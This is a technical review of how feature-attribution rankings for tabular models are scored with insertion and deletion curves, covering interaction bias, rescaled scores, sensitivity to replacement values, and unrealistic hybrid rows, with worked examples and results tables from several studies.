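$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ABC}] = \frac{n+1}{2} \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\,\Delta_u.$$

Single features contribute nothing to the expected insertion ABC, while each pair contributes $-(n+1)/6$ times its interaction and each triple $-(n+1)/4$ times. In the model with A and B, the expected insertion ABC is $-3/6 \times 0.40 = -0.20$. The correct ranking scores −0.15 on the insertion test and 0.25 on the deletion test, and the wrong ranking scores −0.25 and 0.15. Anyone who used the line as the random control would therefore wrongly judge the correct ranking worse than random on insertion and the wrong ranking better than random on deletion.

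Adding the two ABCs removes this bias. The deletion test runs through the ranking backwards, so there an interaction waits for the member that the ranking placed first. With $\text{first}(u)$ for that member's position, the total is

$$\text{ABC}_{\text{ins}} + \text{ABC}_{\text{del}} = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \bigl(n + 1 - \text{first}(u) - \text{last}(u)\bigr)\,\Delta_u.$$

When the ranking is shuffled, the first member is on average as far from the start as the last member is from the end. Their positions therefore add up to $n+1$ on average, so the expected total is zero regardless of the interactions. For A and B, the correct ranking has a total of 0.10 and the wrong one has −0.10. A tester who reports the total knows the average of the random control without running it, but still needs random orders to measure the spread.

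### Exact Shapley values can lose

Hama and colleagues also give a case where sorting by exact Shapley values does not maximise the AUC. It has three features with $\Delta_1 = 3$, $\Delta_2 = 2$, $\Delta_3 = 1$, a starting output of zero, and one interaction, $\Delta_{12} = A$. The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its members, so the three values are $3 + A/2$, $2 + A/2$ and 1. With $A = -1.5$ they are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley order is 1, 2, 3.

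| Ranking | Insertion outputs | AUC | Insertion ABC | Deletion ABC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3.5, 4.5 | 10 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4, 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 3, 4.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

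The order 1, 3, 2 scores higher on the insertion test, 11.5 to 11. Once the tester has replaced feature 1, feature 2 adds only 0.5 because the two overlap, while feature 3 still adds 1. The Shapley value also averages over orders in which feature 2 comes before feature 1 and adds its full 2, but the AUC uses only the increment from the order under test. (The published working for the order 1, 2, 3 has $\Delta_1$ where $\Delta_3$ belongs, but its total, $14 + 2A$, is correct.)

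The reversal happens for any $A$ between −2 and −1. It needs at least three features, because with two the interaction always takes effect at the second step, whatever the order. Hama and colleagues consider neither measure wrong, since the two have different definitions and each is a reasonable proxy for the other. A slightly lower insertion area therefore doesn't necessarily mean that SHAP software has miscalculated. The calculation may be exact and the model may contain overlapping features.

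On the deletion test, and on the total, the Shapley order wins in this example. There is a general reason for the second result. In the formula for the total, a pair's weight is the average of the weights its two members have as single features, and the Shapley value splits the pair's interaction equally between them. So if no interaction involves more than two features, the total reduces to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (n + 1 - 2j)\,\phi_{(j)},$$

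where $\phi_{(j)}$ is the Shapley value of the feature ranked $j$th, counted as a change from $x$ to $x'$. Sorting by Shapley value then always maximises it. Interactions among three or more features can break the rule, because the Shapley value credits every member while the total depends only on where the first and last ones stand.

Experiments on real data also find orders that do better than the Shapley order on some scores. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) changes how much weight the Shapley average gives to feature sets of different sizes, and picks the weights that minimise the area under a curve. The curve plots the distance between the original prediction and the model's expected output given the features added so far. On four regression datasets, the resulting orders had lower error on this measure than Shapley orders, as expected for a method tuned to minimise it. They also reached a lower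 mean squared error with fewer features.

### Models for which Shapley order is best

Hama and colleagues prove that Shapley order maximises the AUC if the model is an increasing function of an additive one. Logistic regression, the main example, computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The S-shaped curve creates interactions of every order on the probability scale, but the best ranking is the same as on the additive scale. The result also applies to log-linear models and naive Bayes classifiers.

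The proof compares two rankings that differ by swapping two neighbours. The swap changes only the point on the curve between the two replacements. At that point, the order with the larger additive effect first has the larger sum, and an increasing function turns the larger sum into a larger output. Swapping any two neighbours that are out of order therefore improves the ranking, until the features are in order of their additive effects. The Shapley values have the same order, because adding the feature with the larger effect to any given set raises the output more. For a smooth increasing function, integrated gradients gives this order too.

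The relevant effect of a feature in logistic regression is its coefficient times the difference between the reference value and the original value.

Even the best order can score badly against the straight line. For example, if a logistic model's log-odds fall from 4 to −2 in two equal steps, its probabilities are 0.98, 0.73 and 0.12. The line is at 0.55 halfway along, so the deletion ABC is −0.18, although no order could do better.

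For boosted trees, the theorem applies only if each tree splits on a single feature, because the ensemble's log-odds are then a sum of one-feature functions. If trees combine features, the order given by SHAP values computed in log-odds can differ from the order that produces the best probability curve.

The best order also depends on how the test removes features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) derives that, for a linear model whose features are removed by adding random noise, sorting by raw weight is best, whatever the row's values. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) describes a curve that replaces hybrid rows with averages over similar real rows. It gives an intuitive argument that attributions based on substituted values should do better on the ordinary ABC, and those based on conditional averages should do better on this alternative.

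### Signed and absolute rankings

The ABC tests a signed ranking. In the additive case, the feature in position $j$ has weight $(n+1)/2 - j$. For four features, the weights are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The two ends of the ranking count most, and features with little effect belong in the middle.

Some testers instead rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. *EvalAttAI* (2023) does this for pixels in images. This ranking shows which features moved the prediction most in either direction, but the area under the curve is not a suitable test of it. Suppose a house is priced at 300, and replacing four features changes the price by +30, +10, −5 and −25, to 310. The signed ranking has an ABC of 90 on both tests. Deleting in order of absolute size gives prices of 300, 330, 305, 315 and 310 and an ABC of −35, which is worse than the random average of zero even though the attributions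 are exactly right.

The absolute ranking still scores lower than the signed one when the curve measures absolute distance from the original price. Its four distances are 30, 5, 15 and 10, which average 15. The signed order +30, +10, −5, −25 has distances of 30, 40, 35 and 10, which average 28.75. Cumulative removal lets opposite effects cancel, so a ranking by size looks weak when it places two strong opposing features next to each other. A tester who cares about size can replace each feature separately and compare the changes with the attributions. When all the effects point the same way, as in the loan example, the two rankings are the same.

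### What an order leaves out

Scores like the area under the curve test only the order of the attributions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes this point about the averaged drop of Samek and colleagues. If an applicant is told that missed payments lowered the model's output by 0.40, a good area does not confirm that number.

Some tests check the sizes of attributions, but interactions between features are a problem for them too. One, sensitivity-n, compares the sum of the removed features' attributions with the change in the output. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) give a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, no pair of attributions can pass the test, because removing one feature changes nothing, so each attribution should be 0, but removing both changes the output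 by 1, so the two should add up to 1.

A ranking also has to be nested, meaning that its top two features must include its top one, but the best pair of features may not include the best single feature. Suppose replacing income alone raises an output by 0.30, and replacing debt or job tenure alone raises it by 0.10, but replacing debt and tenure together raises it by 0.70. Income is the best single feature, but the best pair is debt and tenure. If the effect of income simply adds to the rest, ranking income last gives the largest area, with outputs of 0, 0.10, 0.70 and 1.00 as debt, tenure and income are replaced in turn. Starting with income gives at most 0, 0.30, 0.40 and 1.00.

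The ranking with the best area under the curve may not give the best set of features at every size. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), which trains an explainer to optimise the area directly, identifies a condition that guarantees it does. The condition is that the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below, and additive models meet it. For other models, a reader who wants only the top three features should use a score that covers only the first three.

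### Comparing areas across models

Suppose a bank has a boosted-tree model and a neural network for the same loans, and SHAP rankings get a larger deletion ABC on the tree model. The bank can't conclude that the explanations of the tree model are more faithful.

Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two linear models of four yes-or-no features. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. For a row of four ones, both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. They score rankings by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop below the original output, here over the $n$ removals. The correct ranking scores 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second model concentrates its weight on one feature. Measuring from a straight line would not remove this difference,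 since both curves run from 1 to 0 and so have the same line.

Interactions can cause larger differences. In another pair of their models, the features form two groups of two, worth 0.7 and 0.3. In one model a group counts if either of its features is present, and in the other only if both are. They searched all the removal orders and found scores from 0.325 to 0.60 for the "either" model and from 0.65 to 0.925 for the "both" model, so the worst ranking on the second model scores higher than the best ranking on the first.

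Trained models show the same pattern. Edin and colleagues computed the limits exactly for text classifiers on short Yelp reviews. The highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They also found eleven studies published at leading machine-learning venues that had compared such scores across models.

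Their remedy is to rescale each score by its limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}.$$

After rescaling, the best order for a given model and row scores 1 and the worst scores 0. (The paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest score in the numerator, but its printed equation subtracts the highest, which would give 0 and −1.) The paper reports Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after rescaling on five text datasets, where 1 means no change. When the most important words were removed first, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for rankings of models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods within a model.

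Edin and colleagues conclude that testers should rescale whenever they compare models, even two copies trained from different random seeds, but can skip it when ranking methods on one model. They add that they tried too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. Rescaling cannot change the order of the methods for a single row, but it can over a dataset, because it gives more weight to rows where the gap between the limits is small. The order of removal hardly matters in those rows, so a tester should check that they don't dominate the average.

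Finding the limits by trying every order is impractical beyond a dozen or so features. Edin and colleagues approximate them with a beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five orders was enough on most of their datasets, but news articles required 1,000, possibly because some words matter only in combination. For tables, the limits can often be computed exactly, because the output depends on which features the tester has replaced and not on their order. With 20 features, there are about a million hybrid rows, compared with $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. A program can find both limits by going through the sets of replaced features by size and keeping the highest and lowest running totals for each set.

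Even after rescaling, random orders score differently on different models. A random order averages 0.42 on the "either" model and 0.83 on the "both" model, which rescale to 0.33 and 0.67. A rescaled score of 0.50 is therefore better than random on one model and worse on the other. Reporting the random average next to the two limits solves this, and it takes little extra computation once the program has run all the hybrid rows.

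Dividing the curve by the original output takes less computation but is less reliable. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) does this with a classifier's raw scores and notes that the area can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In regression, the division fails if the original prediction is zero and turns the curve upside down if it is negative.

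## How much does the result depend on the replacement values?

Replacement values can greatly change a deletion score even when the model, prediction and ranking stay the same. Hama and colleagues give an example in which an image classifier recognises an albatross and the pixels are deleted in one fixed order. The area under the deletion curve is 0.27 when black replaces the deleted pixels, 0.37 with white, 0.66 with a mean image and 0.98 with a blurred copy. A smaller area indicates a better ranking, so the same ranking scores well with black and poorly with a blurred copy.

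These figures concern the size of the score, but someone using deletion curves to choose an attribution method needs to know whether a different replacement would change which method wins. A new replacement rule could halve every method's score without changing their order, or reverse the order while barely changing the average score. The main tabular experiments, from 2021 and 2022, give good evidence about size but much less about order.

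### Three checks on the curve

Hameed and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022 on one synthetic and four public datasets: Adult (census records), German credit, Spambase (emails) and HAR (561 columns of readings from motion sensors). The model was always a small neural network. They ranked features with integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP. Kernel SHAP works on any model by sampling sets of features, while Deep SHAP exploits the structure of neural networks. They removed features in three ways, using the median, a draw from the feature's marginal distribution, or the value furthest from the original. With several explainer baselines, local and global rankings, and three trials of everything, they count 1,350 experiments. (That total requires five explainer baselines, but the paper lists four.)

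They add three checks to each curve of the model's performance.

A horizontal line shows the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between features and outcome, so such a model can learn little beyond how common each outcome is. Losing information should only bring a working model down to roughly that level. For example, if 70% of applicants repay, a model with no information about an applicant can still be right 70% of the time by always predicting repayment. If accuracy falls to 40% after the tester replaces two features, lost information can't explain the whole drop, and the replacement values must be pushing the model toward wrong predictions.

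Hameed and colleagues add four columns of random numbers to the data before training and draw a vertical line at the rank of the highest-placed one (for local explanations, the best average rank). Features to the right of the line rank below noise, so the shape of the curve there deserves little attention. This check on faithfulness can mislead because a network can overfit to a noise column, especially on a table as small as German credit, which has 1,000 rows. An accurate attribution would then rank the noise above a real feature that the network ignores.

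The remaining check is the usual random control.

### The most distant value

The horizontal and vertical lines bound a region that a curve should not enter. A curve enters it only if performance drops below that of the shuffled-label model while the tester is still removing features that rank above noise. Hameed and colleagues treat this region as infeasible and measure the area of the part of it that lies between the curve and the horizontal line.

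| Replacement rule | Infeasible area, local explanations | Infeasible area, global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Marginal draws | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Most distant value | 0.024 | 0.012 |

The synthetic dataset helps to interpret these numbers because Hameed and colleagues generated its labels from known coefficients, so they could draw the curve that a correct ranking ought to produce. The curves for the median and for marginal draws declined similarly. With the most distant value, performance collapsed as the first 15% of features were removed and soon fell below the horizontal line. HAR and Spambase also showed steep drops. A tester who looked only at steepness would have judged these rankings excellent, and Hameed and colleagues conclude that a steeper decline doesn't necessarily show that an explanation is good.

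They attribute the collapse to inputs unlike the training data. I think the rule has another defect that would cause a collapse even on rows that look like the training data.

The rule reverses the information in a feature instead of discarding it. A debt ratio in the upper half of its range becomes the lowest possible one, and a ratio in the lower half becomes the highest. A model that uses debt correctly will then treat heavy debtors as debt-free, and the reverse, so it will do worse than a model with no data at all. The infeasible area does not distinguish this effect from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. On Adult, where eight of the 14 features are categorical, the curves did not always cross the line. For a categorical feature, the rule picks another category at random, which is much closer to marginal sampling.

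The averages in the table pool every attribution method, so they can't show which performs best. Median replacement and marginal draws are almost equal in how rarely they push performance below the floor, but they could still rank the methods differently. Hameed and colleagues compared the methods directly and found that the curves mostly agreed, with Kernel SHAP as the outlier on Adult and HAR. For HAR, they suspect that 50 reference rows were too few for 561 features. The comparison used only median replacement, so it doesn't show whether Kernel SHAP would be an outlier under another rule.

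### Changing the explainer baseline

Hameed and colleagues also varied the explainer baseline, which changes the ranking itself. They tried the five training rows nearest the explained row, the column medians, a sample of training rows, and training rows from the class opposite the predicted one. They scored each baseline by the area between its curve and the random-order curve, where a larger area is better.

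| Explainer baseline | Area from random, local explanations | Area from random, global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Median | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Training sample | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

For local explanations, the best baseline scores six times as high as the worst. This is probably because the nearest rows often share values with the explained row, and a feature gets zero attribution if they all share its value. Rows from the opposite class differ from the explained row in the very features that could flip the prediction, and flipped predictions lower a performance curve.

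The gap nearly disappears for global explanations, which average absolute attributions over many rows. Averaging probably smooths out much of the noise in individual rankings. Signs may also matter, because the published algorithm sorts local attributions without taking their absolute values.

These areas are averages over all three replacement rules, including replacement with the most distant value, so the order of the baselines may not hold under each rule. One pair, the opposite-class and nearest-neighbour baselines, can be compared directly under median replacement. With global Deep SHAP rankings, the opposite-class curve was consistently further from random than the nearest-neighbour curve.

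A year earlier, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, tested six explainer baselines on five tabular datasets. They computed attributions with Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks that acts roughly like a one-step version of integrated gradients. They then masked the top-ranked features with random noise and recorded the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that accounts for unequal class sizes. They used a network with a single hidden layer because deeper networks tend to dampen noise at the input, which would have hidden the effect of masking.

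No baseline was best in every case. Uniform draws and the most distant row often did little or no better than a random baseline. A constant, a blurred row, Gaussian noise around the original values and a sample of training rows all did reasonably well. On a card-fraud dataset, all six performed equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data. The constant fits this idea poorly, because it did reasonably well even though a single fixed row hardly resembles a distribution.

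Hameed and colleagues raise three objections to this study. First, some of its baselines come from image processing and make little sense for tables. Blurring, for example, mixes each value with its neighbours, but the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. Haug and colleagues averaged over 1,000 column orders to reduce this problem. Second, the baselines that rely on sampling used only ten rows. Third, and most seriously, every experiment used the same replacement rule, so a low score could mean that a baseline produced bad attributions or only that it was a poor match for this rule. Hameed and colleagues describe the rule as Gaussian blur and warn that it can produce extreme values in tables. Haug and colleagues call it random noise, but the objection to using a single rule applies in either case.

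The two studies' results also differ for constants. Haug and colleagues found that a constant did about as well as a training sample. In the local results of Hameed and colleagues, the constant was the median, and it scored less than half as much as a training sample. The cause of the difference is hard to identify because the studies used different constants, replacement rules and scores.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) avoids the replacement rule by judging attributions on practical tasks, such as detecting features that a model uses spuriously. On five tabular datasets and on images, integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with the minimum of each feature, though both were often close to guessing. The choice of baseline can therefore affect results even without a deletion test. According to the paper, nobody can tell in advance which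 baseline is right for a task without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

### House prices in Bangalore

The regression experiments of Hama and colleagues provide more useful evidence on how the methods rank. They compared Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME with two simpler methods, the plain gradient and input × gradient. The plain gradient ranks features by how fast the output rises as each feature increases. Input × gradient multiplies that rate by the feature's value.

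Their first model predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features. They kept 1,591 complete records, trained a neural network on 80% of them and ran the tests on held-out houses. They report 391 held-out houses, although 20% of 1,591 is 318. For each house, they found the 20 nearest held-out houses that differed from it in at least 12 features, and used the one with the most different predicted price as the reference row. Requiring many differing features makes the ranking task harder, choosing from the nearest rows limits the unrealistic hybrids, and a large price gap ensures that there is a difference to explain.

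Kernel SHAP had the highest insertion ABC, 0.628 in units of ten million rupees, against 0.572 for integrated gradients. Each average has a standard error of about 0.03, but both methods ranked features for the same houses, so they can be compared house by house. The average difference was 0.057 with a standard error of 0.007, so the gap is probably not noise. On deletion, DeepLIFT (0.425), Kernel SHAP (0.423) and integrated gradients (0.422) were nearly tied. LIME scored 0.499 on insertion and 0.395 on deletion. The plain gradient did worse than random orders on both tests.

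### Electron collisions at CERN

The Bangalore experiment used one way of choosing reference rows, but Hama and colleagues used three on their second dataset, which describes particle collisions recorded at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The model predicts the invariant mass of a pair of electrons from 16 features, such as momentum, energy and charge. Half of these features can be calculated from the others. With 16 features there are only 65,536 hybrids for each pair of rows, so Hama and colleagues could compute the Shapley values exactly instead of sampling.

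They tested 2,000 held-out collisions with these reference rows:

- **Matched rows.** The reference row differs in all 16 features, is among the 20 nearest such rows and has the most different prediction of those 20.
- **Random pairs.** The reference row is another held-out collision chosen at random.
- **Average row.** Every feature takes its average value. The charge is then close to zero, although every particle in the data has a charge of +1 or −1.

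The table gives the average ABCs in GeV, the unit of mass in the data.

| Method | Matched, insertion | Matched, deletion | Random pairs, insertion | Random pairs, deletion | Average row, insertion | Average row, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 18.5 | 16.8 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 7.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.3 | 16.3 | 28.4 | 10.6 | 21.5 | 6.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 18.1 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 11.5 | 21.3 | 7.3 |
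| LIME | 17.3 | 15.8 | 27.0 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Input × gradient | 7.6 | 7.9 | 14.7 | 1.8 | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| Plain gradient | −1.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −5.6 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Random order | −0.4 | −0.3 | 3.8 | −3.8 | 4.2 | −4.3 |

The sizes of the scores change a lot. With the same model and the same explained collisions, going from matched rows to random pairs raises Kernel SHAP's insertion score by nearly two thirds and lowers its deletion score by almost a third. This is partly because the predicted masses are never negative but sometimes very high, so a curve has more room to rise above the straight line than to fall below it. In one pair the insertion area exceeded 150 GeV, although no mass in the data is above 110. Interactions also contribute. With random pairs, Kernel SHAP's insertion score is 18.6 higher than its deletion score, but even random orders, which involve no ranking skill, show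 a gap of 7.6.

### Which methods keep their places?

Kernel SHAP ranks first in all six columns. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT never fall below 88% of its score, and the plain gradient is never close to these three. Most of the ranking therefore stays the same even when the size of the scores changes greatly.

LIME and input × gradient do change places, with LIME ahead when the replacement values come from matched rows and behind when they come from the average row. On insertion, LIME goes from 9.7 ahead to 9.7 behind, and on deletion from 7.9 ahead to 4.5 behind. The standard errors of these scores are all below 0.25, so chance can't explain the reversal. The order also reverses when the insertion and deletion scores are added, which cancels the bias from interactions. LIME then leads 33.2 to 15.6 with matched rows and trails 13.3 to 27.6 with the average row.

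A few other methods also swap ranks. For example, LIME passes DeepLIFT on insertion with random pairs. The gaps between the swapped methods are small compared with the standard errors.

Hama and colleagues suggest that input × gradient may do comparatively well with the average row because it does not use reference data. Their scaling of the features suggests a more specific explanation. They rescaled every feature to average zero, so a feature's value is its difference from the average, and input × gradient estimates how much the output changes when the average replaces that value. For example, if a linear model gives a feature a weight of 2 and its value is 1.5, its attribution is 3, and replacing it with the average lowers the output by exactly 3. If the reference row has a value of 2.5 instead, the replacement raises the output by 2, so the attribution has the wrong sign.

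*Back to the Baseline* proves a general version of this for linear models. When zeros replace the removed features, input × gradient, integrated gradients and two methods that hide parts of the input all get the best possible deletion score. They score this high because they match the test, and they can score lower with a different replacement value.

A mismatch between reference rows doesn't explain LIME's fall, because Hama and colleagues used the same row for LIME and the test. The only reason they give for its poor result is that the average row is unphysical.

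In every column, Kernel SHAP computed its attributions from the same reference row that the test then substituted, as did integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Changing that row therefore changed both the explainer baseline and the replacement values. Kernel SHAP's steady lead shows that it does well when its attributions are computed from the test's own replacement values. A bank that computes attributions from a training sample and tests them with medians does not meet that condition. Hameed and colleagues varied the two choices separately, but their summary areas average over the attribution methods. Neither study establishes whether Kernel SHAP would stay ahead if only the replacement rule changed.

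### Agreement between insertion and deletion

The reference row also affects whether the two tests agree about individual predictions. In an additive model, a row's insertion and deletion ABCs are always equal, so their correlation across rows would be 1. Hama and colleagues report these correlations for the CERN model:

| Reference row | Features that differ, on average | Correlation for Kernel SHAP | Correlation for integrated gradients |
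|---|---|---|---|
| Matched rows | 16 | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| Random pairs | 15.0 | −0.276 | −0.297 |
| Average row | 16 | 0.587 | 0.499 |

A collision that scores well on insertion usually scores well on deletion too when the rows are matched, but tends to score slightly worse on deletion when the pairs are random. The number of replaced features hardly varies, so it cannot explain this difference. The distance between the rows is a more plausible cause. Random pairs are often far apart, so interactions between features can have larger effects and more predictions reach the lower limit of zero.

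Kernel SHAP has the best average on both tests even where the correlation is negative, so this disagreement doesn't change which method ranks first. It matters more to someone who uses the scores to find badly explained predictions, because with random pairs the insertion and deletion scores would identify different ones.

### Newer evidence

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that replacement values matter but adds little on tabular rankings. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark of tabular models that lose some of their features, compares filling the gaps with mean values, random values and each model's own method, and finds that models perform best with the mean. The benchmark does not test explanations, but an accuracy-based deletion curve would therefore fall less steeply with means than with random values, even if the feature ranking were the same.

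The clearest changes in the ranking of attribution methods come from image studies. *Back to the Baseline* scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that their ranking under deletion depended heavily on the replacement. Their ranking under insertion varied much less across 11 replacements, which the paper attributes to the unfamiliar images at the start of every insertion curve. The CERN results do not show this difference, since LIME and input × gradient swap places on both tests. Møller and colleagues used two kinds of replacement in their 2026 evaluation, also on images, because rankings were known to be sensitive to this choice.

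*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) covers far more tables than the earlier studies, applying LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation to three types of model on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time, here with its mean, and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution. The three methods had almost the same deletion scores, for which lower is better. Among models with F1 scores of 70% to 75%, for instance, the averages on correctly classified rows were 0.488 for feature ablation, 0.495 for LIME and 0.500 for Kernel SHAP. Differences that small could easily depend on the replacement rule, but Pereira and colleagues report no results for other rules.

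Pereira and colleagues' other faithfulness score does show how much a method can gain by resembling the test. To compute it, they replace features and check whether the changes in output agree with the attributions. Feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 across their groups of models, while Kernel SHAP never averaged above 0.57. They think this is because feature ablation alters the input in a similar way to the test, and they consider the deletion score a fairer comparison.

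*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) repeated its deletion and insertion tests with five random seeds for the background data. With every seed, the rankings beat random orders on average over 30 sales series. The advantage varied widely between series, with a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.24 on deletion. Repeating a test with new seeds guards against an unlucky draw, but it doesn't show how the results would change under a different replacement rule.

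## Do impossible inputs invalidate the test?

The CERN data include each electron's momentum in two directions across the beam, $p_x$ and $p_y$, and its transverse momentum $p_t$, where $p_t^2 = p_x^2 + p_y^2$. An electron with components of 3 and 4 GeV has a transverse momentum of 5 GeV. If a tester replaces the 3 with 12 and keeps the other values, the row still lists a transverse momentum of 5 GeV, although the components now imply 12.6 GeV. No electron could have these values, but the model still returns a mass, which becomes a point on the curve.

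Replacing values in any table with related columns can produce impossible rows. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses gender requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

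The objection is that a change in output on such rows has two possible explanations. The model may have relied on information in the removed feature, or the hybrid row may lie where the model had little or no training data, so that its behaviour there is more or less arbitrary. The curve shows only the size of the change, so nobody can tell from it which explanation applies.

Not everyone has seen impossible inputs as a flaw. According to Hama and colleagues, Samek and colleagues chose random noise as their replacement partly to produce images unlike natural ones.

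### Models that agree on every real row

Suppose a table records the same temperature from two thermometers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as a difference from the long-run average. The two readings never differ by more than 1. One model simply returns $x_1$. Another is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\cdot\max(0,\ |x_1 - x_2| - 1).$$

The extra term is zero on every real row, so the two models make identical predictions there and no accuracy test on real data could distinguish them. Replacing $x_2$ with 0 in the row (2, 2) puts the thermometers 2 apart, which raises the extra term to 10 and moves the output from 2 to 12. The row still contains all the information needed for the prediction, because $x_1$ is still 2 and $f$ equals $x_1$ wherever there are data, so the whole change comes from using a hybrid row.

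The table adds a third model, whose extra term applies only when $x_2$ is the higher reading. The reference row is (0, 0) throughout, and a lower area is better.

| Model | $x_1$ deleted first | Area | $x_2$ deleted first | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 + 10\cdot\max(0, \lvert x_1-x_2\rvert-1)$ | 2, 10, 0 | 5.5 | 2, 12, 0 | 6.5 |
| $x_1 + 10\cdot\max(0, x_2-x_1-1)$ | 2, 10, 0 | 5.5 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.5 |

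In the second model, the extra term raises the middle of both curves by 10. This badly distorts the areas, but ranking $x_1$ first still gets the better one. In the third model, ranking $x_2$ first gets the much better area, although $x_2$ has no effect on any prediction the model makes for a real row.

Shapley values don't reveal the mistake. In the third model, the values computed from the same reference row are −3 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, so they also rank $x_2$ first. They agree with the test because both use the model's outputs on the same hybrid rows.

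The problem extends beyond these formulas. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) considers data whose $n$ features vary in only $d$ independent directions, apart from a little noise. Such data satisfy $n-d$ constraints, like the one linking the momenta above. Each constraint can be written as an expression that equals zero on real rows, so adding it to any of the model's inputs doesn't change the predictions on those rows. This produces a large family of models with identical predictions on the data. Marginal sampling can explain two of these models differently, whereas conditional sampling must explain them alike because it runs them only where their predictions agree. A developer can also deliberately build a model that behaves differently on hybrid rows than on real ones.

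### An extreme curve from a trained model

The network that Hama and colleagues trained on the CERN data behaved similarly to the artificial models in the table. The random pair with an insertion ABC above 150 GeV had a deletion ABC near zero. Hama and colleagues call the insertion value anomalously large for data whose masses run from 2 to 110 GeV.

That comparison is imperfect because the ABC is a sum over the rows on the curve. If Hama and colleagues, who plotted the curve, applied their formula as written, the score of 150 GeV averages about 10 GeV across the 15 intermediate rows. A model could produce that score without predicting an impossible mass. The score is still about five times Kernel SHAP's average for random pairs, and Hama and colleagues attribute it to an extraordinary response to artificial rows between the two collisions.

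The deletion score fits this account because the deletion and insertion curves pass through different hybrids, and apparently only the insertion curve included the rows with the extreme outputs. A tester who drew only the deletion curve would have noticed nothing odd.

Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both correctly identified the features behind the jump. Their attributions were therefore right about the function the network computes, and this improved their scores on the test. Whether it should have done so depends on whether anyone needs to know how the network responds to collisions that cannot happen.

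### Correlated features in forests and neural networks

One strange pair doesn't show that hybrid rows systematically distort rankings. Hooker and Mentch investigated that with simulations, published in a journal two years later as Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. They studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. It amounts to the first step of an accuracy-based deletion curve with marginal sampling, taken separately for each feature.

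Their outcome is a weighted sum of ten features, plus a little noise. Five features have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its weight alone should determine its rank. All the features are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both have a weight of 1. They set the correlation between these two to either 0 or 0.9, and trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 rows.

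When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, all three kinds of model gave the ranking that the weights imply. When their correlation was 0.9, the forests and networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other three features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still got the order right.

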